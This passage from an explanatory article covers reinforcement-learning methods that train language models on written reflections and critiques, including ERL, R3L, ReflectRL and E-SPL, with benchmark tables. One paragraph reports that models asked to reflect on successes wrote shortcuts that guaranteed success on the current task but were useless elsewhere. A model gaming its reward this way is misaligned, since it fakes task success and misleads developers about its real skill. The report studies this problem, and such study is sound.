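| Olmo3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 81% in complex environments and 11% in tool use, both in percentage points. One of the two models gained 81 points on Sokoban, 27 on FrozenLake and 11 on HotpotQA. Its Sokoban reward rose from 0.06 to 0.87, a more than 14-fold increase. The other model gained 16, 8 and 3 points respectively.

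The gain on Sokoban is so large partly because the baseline barely learned the game. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails, and a second attempt with advice gives it more chances at a first success. In the last column, the model still tried again, but it saw the record of its first attempt and a general instruction to improve instead of a reflection. Qwen scored 0.59 on Sokoban with this version, so the written reflection accounts for 28 of the 81 points and the rest of the procedure for 53. But on FrozenLake, Qwen did much worse with this version than with outcome rewards alone.

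Hiding the rules also made feedback more useful than usual. A model that had been told how Sokoban works might have learned more from outcome rewards, which could have narrowed the gap.

### Restarting from the mistake

ERL repeats the whole task, even if only the last step was wrong. In *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model identifies the turn where its attempt went wrong and restarts there with written guidance. Training removes the guidance and ignores the steps that both attempts share, so a late error does not count against a good beginning. The paper reports relative improvements of 5% to 52%, which can't be compared directly with ERL's. The method depends on locating the error, which models often do badly. If the model restarts too late, the second attempt still contains the mistake.

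The failures can also come from another model. In *ReflectRL*, Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put a stronger model's failed solutions in the prompt during reinforcement learning and asked the model being trained to find the errors and solve the problem. They gradually reduced the share of such prompts until the model worked from the problem alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.4% on six mathematics tests after this training, compared with 37.0% after training with GRPO.

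The model's own failures helped much less, and a weaker model's failures did harm. The stronger model's solutions stayed correct for longer before going wrong, so they also served as partial solutions. When Bi and colleagues removed either the correct beginning or the error, the benefit shrank, which suggests that the model used both.

### Training prompts and weights together

A developer can keep some lessons in the prompt while training others into the weights. *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes a method, E-SPL, that updates both at the same time. The model attempts each problem five times under each of three prompts, and reinforcement learning uses the 15 attempts to update the weights. A frozen copy of the original model then compares successes with failures under the best prompt and edits that prompt's list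 of principles, making at most two edits per problem. E-SPL sometimes also combines the strengths of several prompts. As in GEPA, the collection of prompts grows over time, but E-SPL rates the prompts using the same attempts it uses for reinforcement learning.

The table shows success rates in percent. The first three columns are for DeepSeek-V3.1 on mathematics competitions, and the last is for gpt-oss-120b on a search task.

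| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BeyondAIME | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt updates only | 57.3 | 48.6 | 40.0 | 34.0 |
| Weight updates only (GRPO) | 56.3 | 50.0 | 38.8 | 44.2 |
| GRPO with 15 attempts per problem | – | 50.5 | 39.2 | – |
| Prompt updates, then weight updates | 58.1 | – | – | – |
| Both together (E-SPL) | 60.6 | 52.7 | 45.1 | 48.6 |

E-SPL did best on all four. Standard GRPO used only five attempts per problem, but tripling that number hardly helped, so E-SPL's extra attempts do not explain its lead. Writing the critiques added about 20% to the training time.

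The BeyondAIME result is the most reliable, because three E-SPL runs averaged 44.8% with a standard deviation of 0.4. The smaller differences are less certain. On the 30-problem AIME, the 2.5-point lead over updating the prompt first and the weights afterwards amounts to less than one problem. On the search task, the 4.4-point lead over GRPO amounts to about three of 64 questions. Still, *Learning, Fast and Slow* also found that updating the prompt and the weights together worked best.

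Zhang and colleagues suggest that prompts suit knowledge people can put into words, while weights suit skills they can't. They didn't measure this division directly, but their results did depend on the task. Prompt updates alone matched GRPO in mathematics but fell far behind it in search.

Some lessons in the prompts were also false. One was a rule for finding the largest number that always divides a certain kind of product. For the product of four consecutive whole numbers, the rule gives 12, but the correct answer is 24. Zhang and colleagues found the mistake by reading the prompt and published a corrected version.

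### Which wrong critiques reach the weights

Methods differ in how they guard against wrong critiques. The revision stage of Constitutional AI trains on the final revisions without comparing them with a known good answer. Scheurer and colleagues' method selects the refinement that most fully follows a person's comment, which filters out refinements that ignore the comment but doesn't detect when the comment itself is wrong.

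ERL checks whether the second attempt worked. Suppose the model writes 50 sound reflections and 50 wrong ones, and the second attempt succeeds 60% of the time after a sound reflection and 10% after a wrong one. ERL then trains the model on 30 successes that followed sound reflections and 5 that followed wrong ones. The successes that followed wrong reflections do limited harm, because step 5 teaches the model the successful attempt and not the reflection. But reinforcement learning also rewards the 5 wrong reflections, and the program may store them for later tasks.

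Shi and colleagues suspect that this happened to Olmo on Sokoban, where removing the stored reflections raised the reward from 0.20 to 0.24. With only 100 test layouts, the difference could also be chance. The filter is even looser on HotpotQA, because an answer that partly matches the correct one earns some reward, and step 5 then trains the model to repeat that answer.

Another safeguard is to criticise only failures. When Shi and colleagues also asked for reflections on successful attempts in early experiments, the model sometimes wrote shortcuts that guaranteed success on the current task but were useless on others, and training became unstable. R3L applies a stricter test and uses only reflections that led to a higher reward when it trains the model to reflect.

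VPD has no such test for a single critique, because the teacher never produces an answer that a program could check. Step 3 trains the teacher to favour correct attempts in general, but a false critique can still distort its probabilities on a particular question, and the student then learns from those distorted probabilities.

No program could filter critiques of Ana's emails in these ways. A developer could filter them with a yes/no verdict like TICL's, but the verdict's mistakes would end up in the weights.

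### What training adds and what it removes

After training, the model no longer needs the critique, so the prompt can contain only the task. The model also applies the lesson when nobody remembers to include it. This is a disadvantage if Ana's style changes, because the model keeps the outdated habit. A model trained with E-SPL still needs the learned prompt to perform at its best, so its prompt can't be shortened as much.

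Training may help smaller models most, since they often fail to act on a critique in the prompt. Qwen3-1.7B gained 28 points from training on its self-critiques, and it answered the test questions with no critiques in the prompt. However, it had to use critiques during training, and the base model could not do this well enough. A developer could avoid this requirement by fine-tuning the small model on revisions written by a larger one, but the small model might copy only their surface features.

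The drawback is that nobody can read or delete a lesson once it is in the weights. Even a saved record of the critiques does not show what the model learned from each one. Zhang and colleagues propose leaving lessons in the prompt at first. If removing one no longer lowers performance, the model may already have absorbed it, and training could move it fully into the weights. This would give Ana time to find and delete a false rule about greetings before training, but the proposal is untested.
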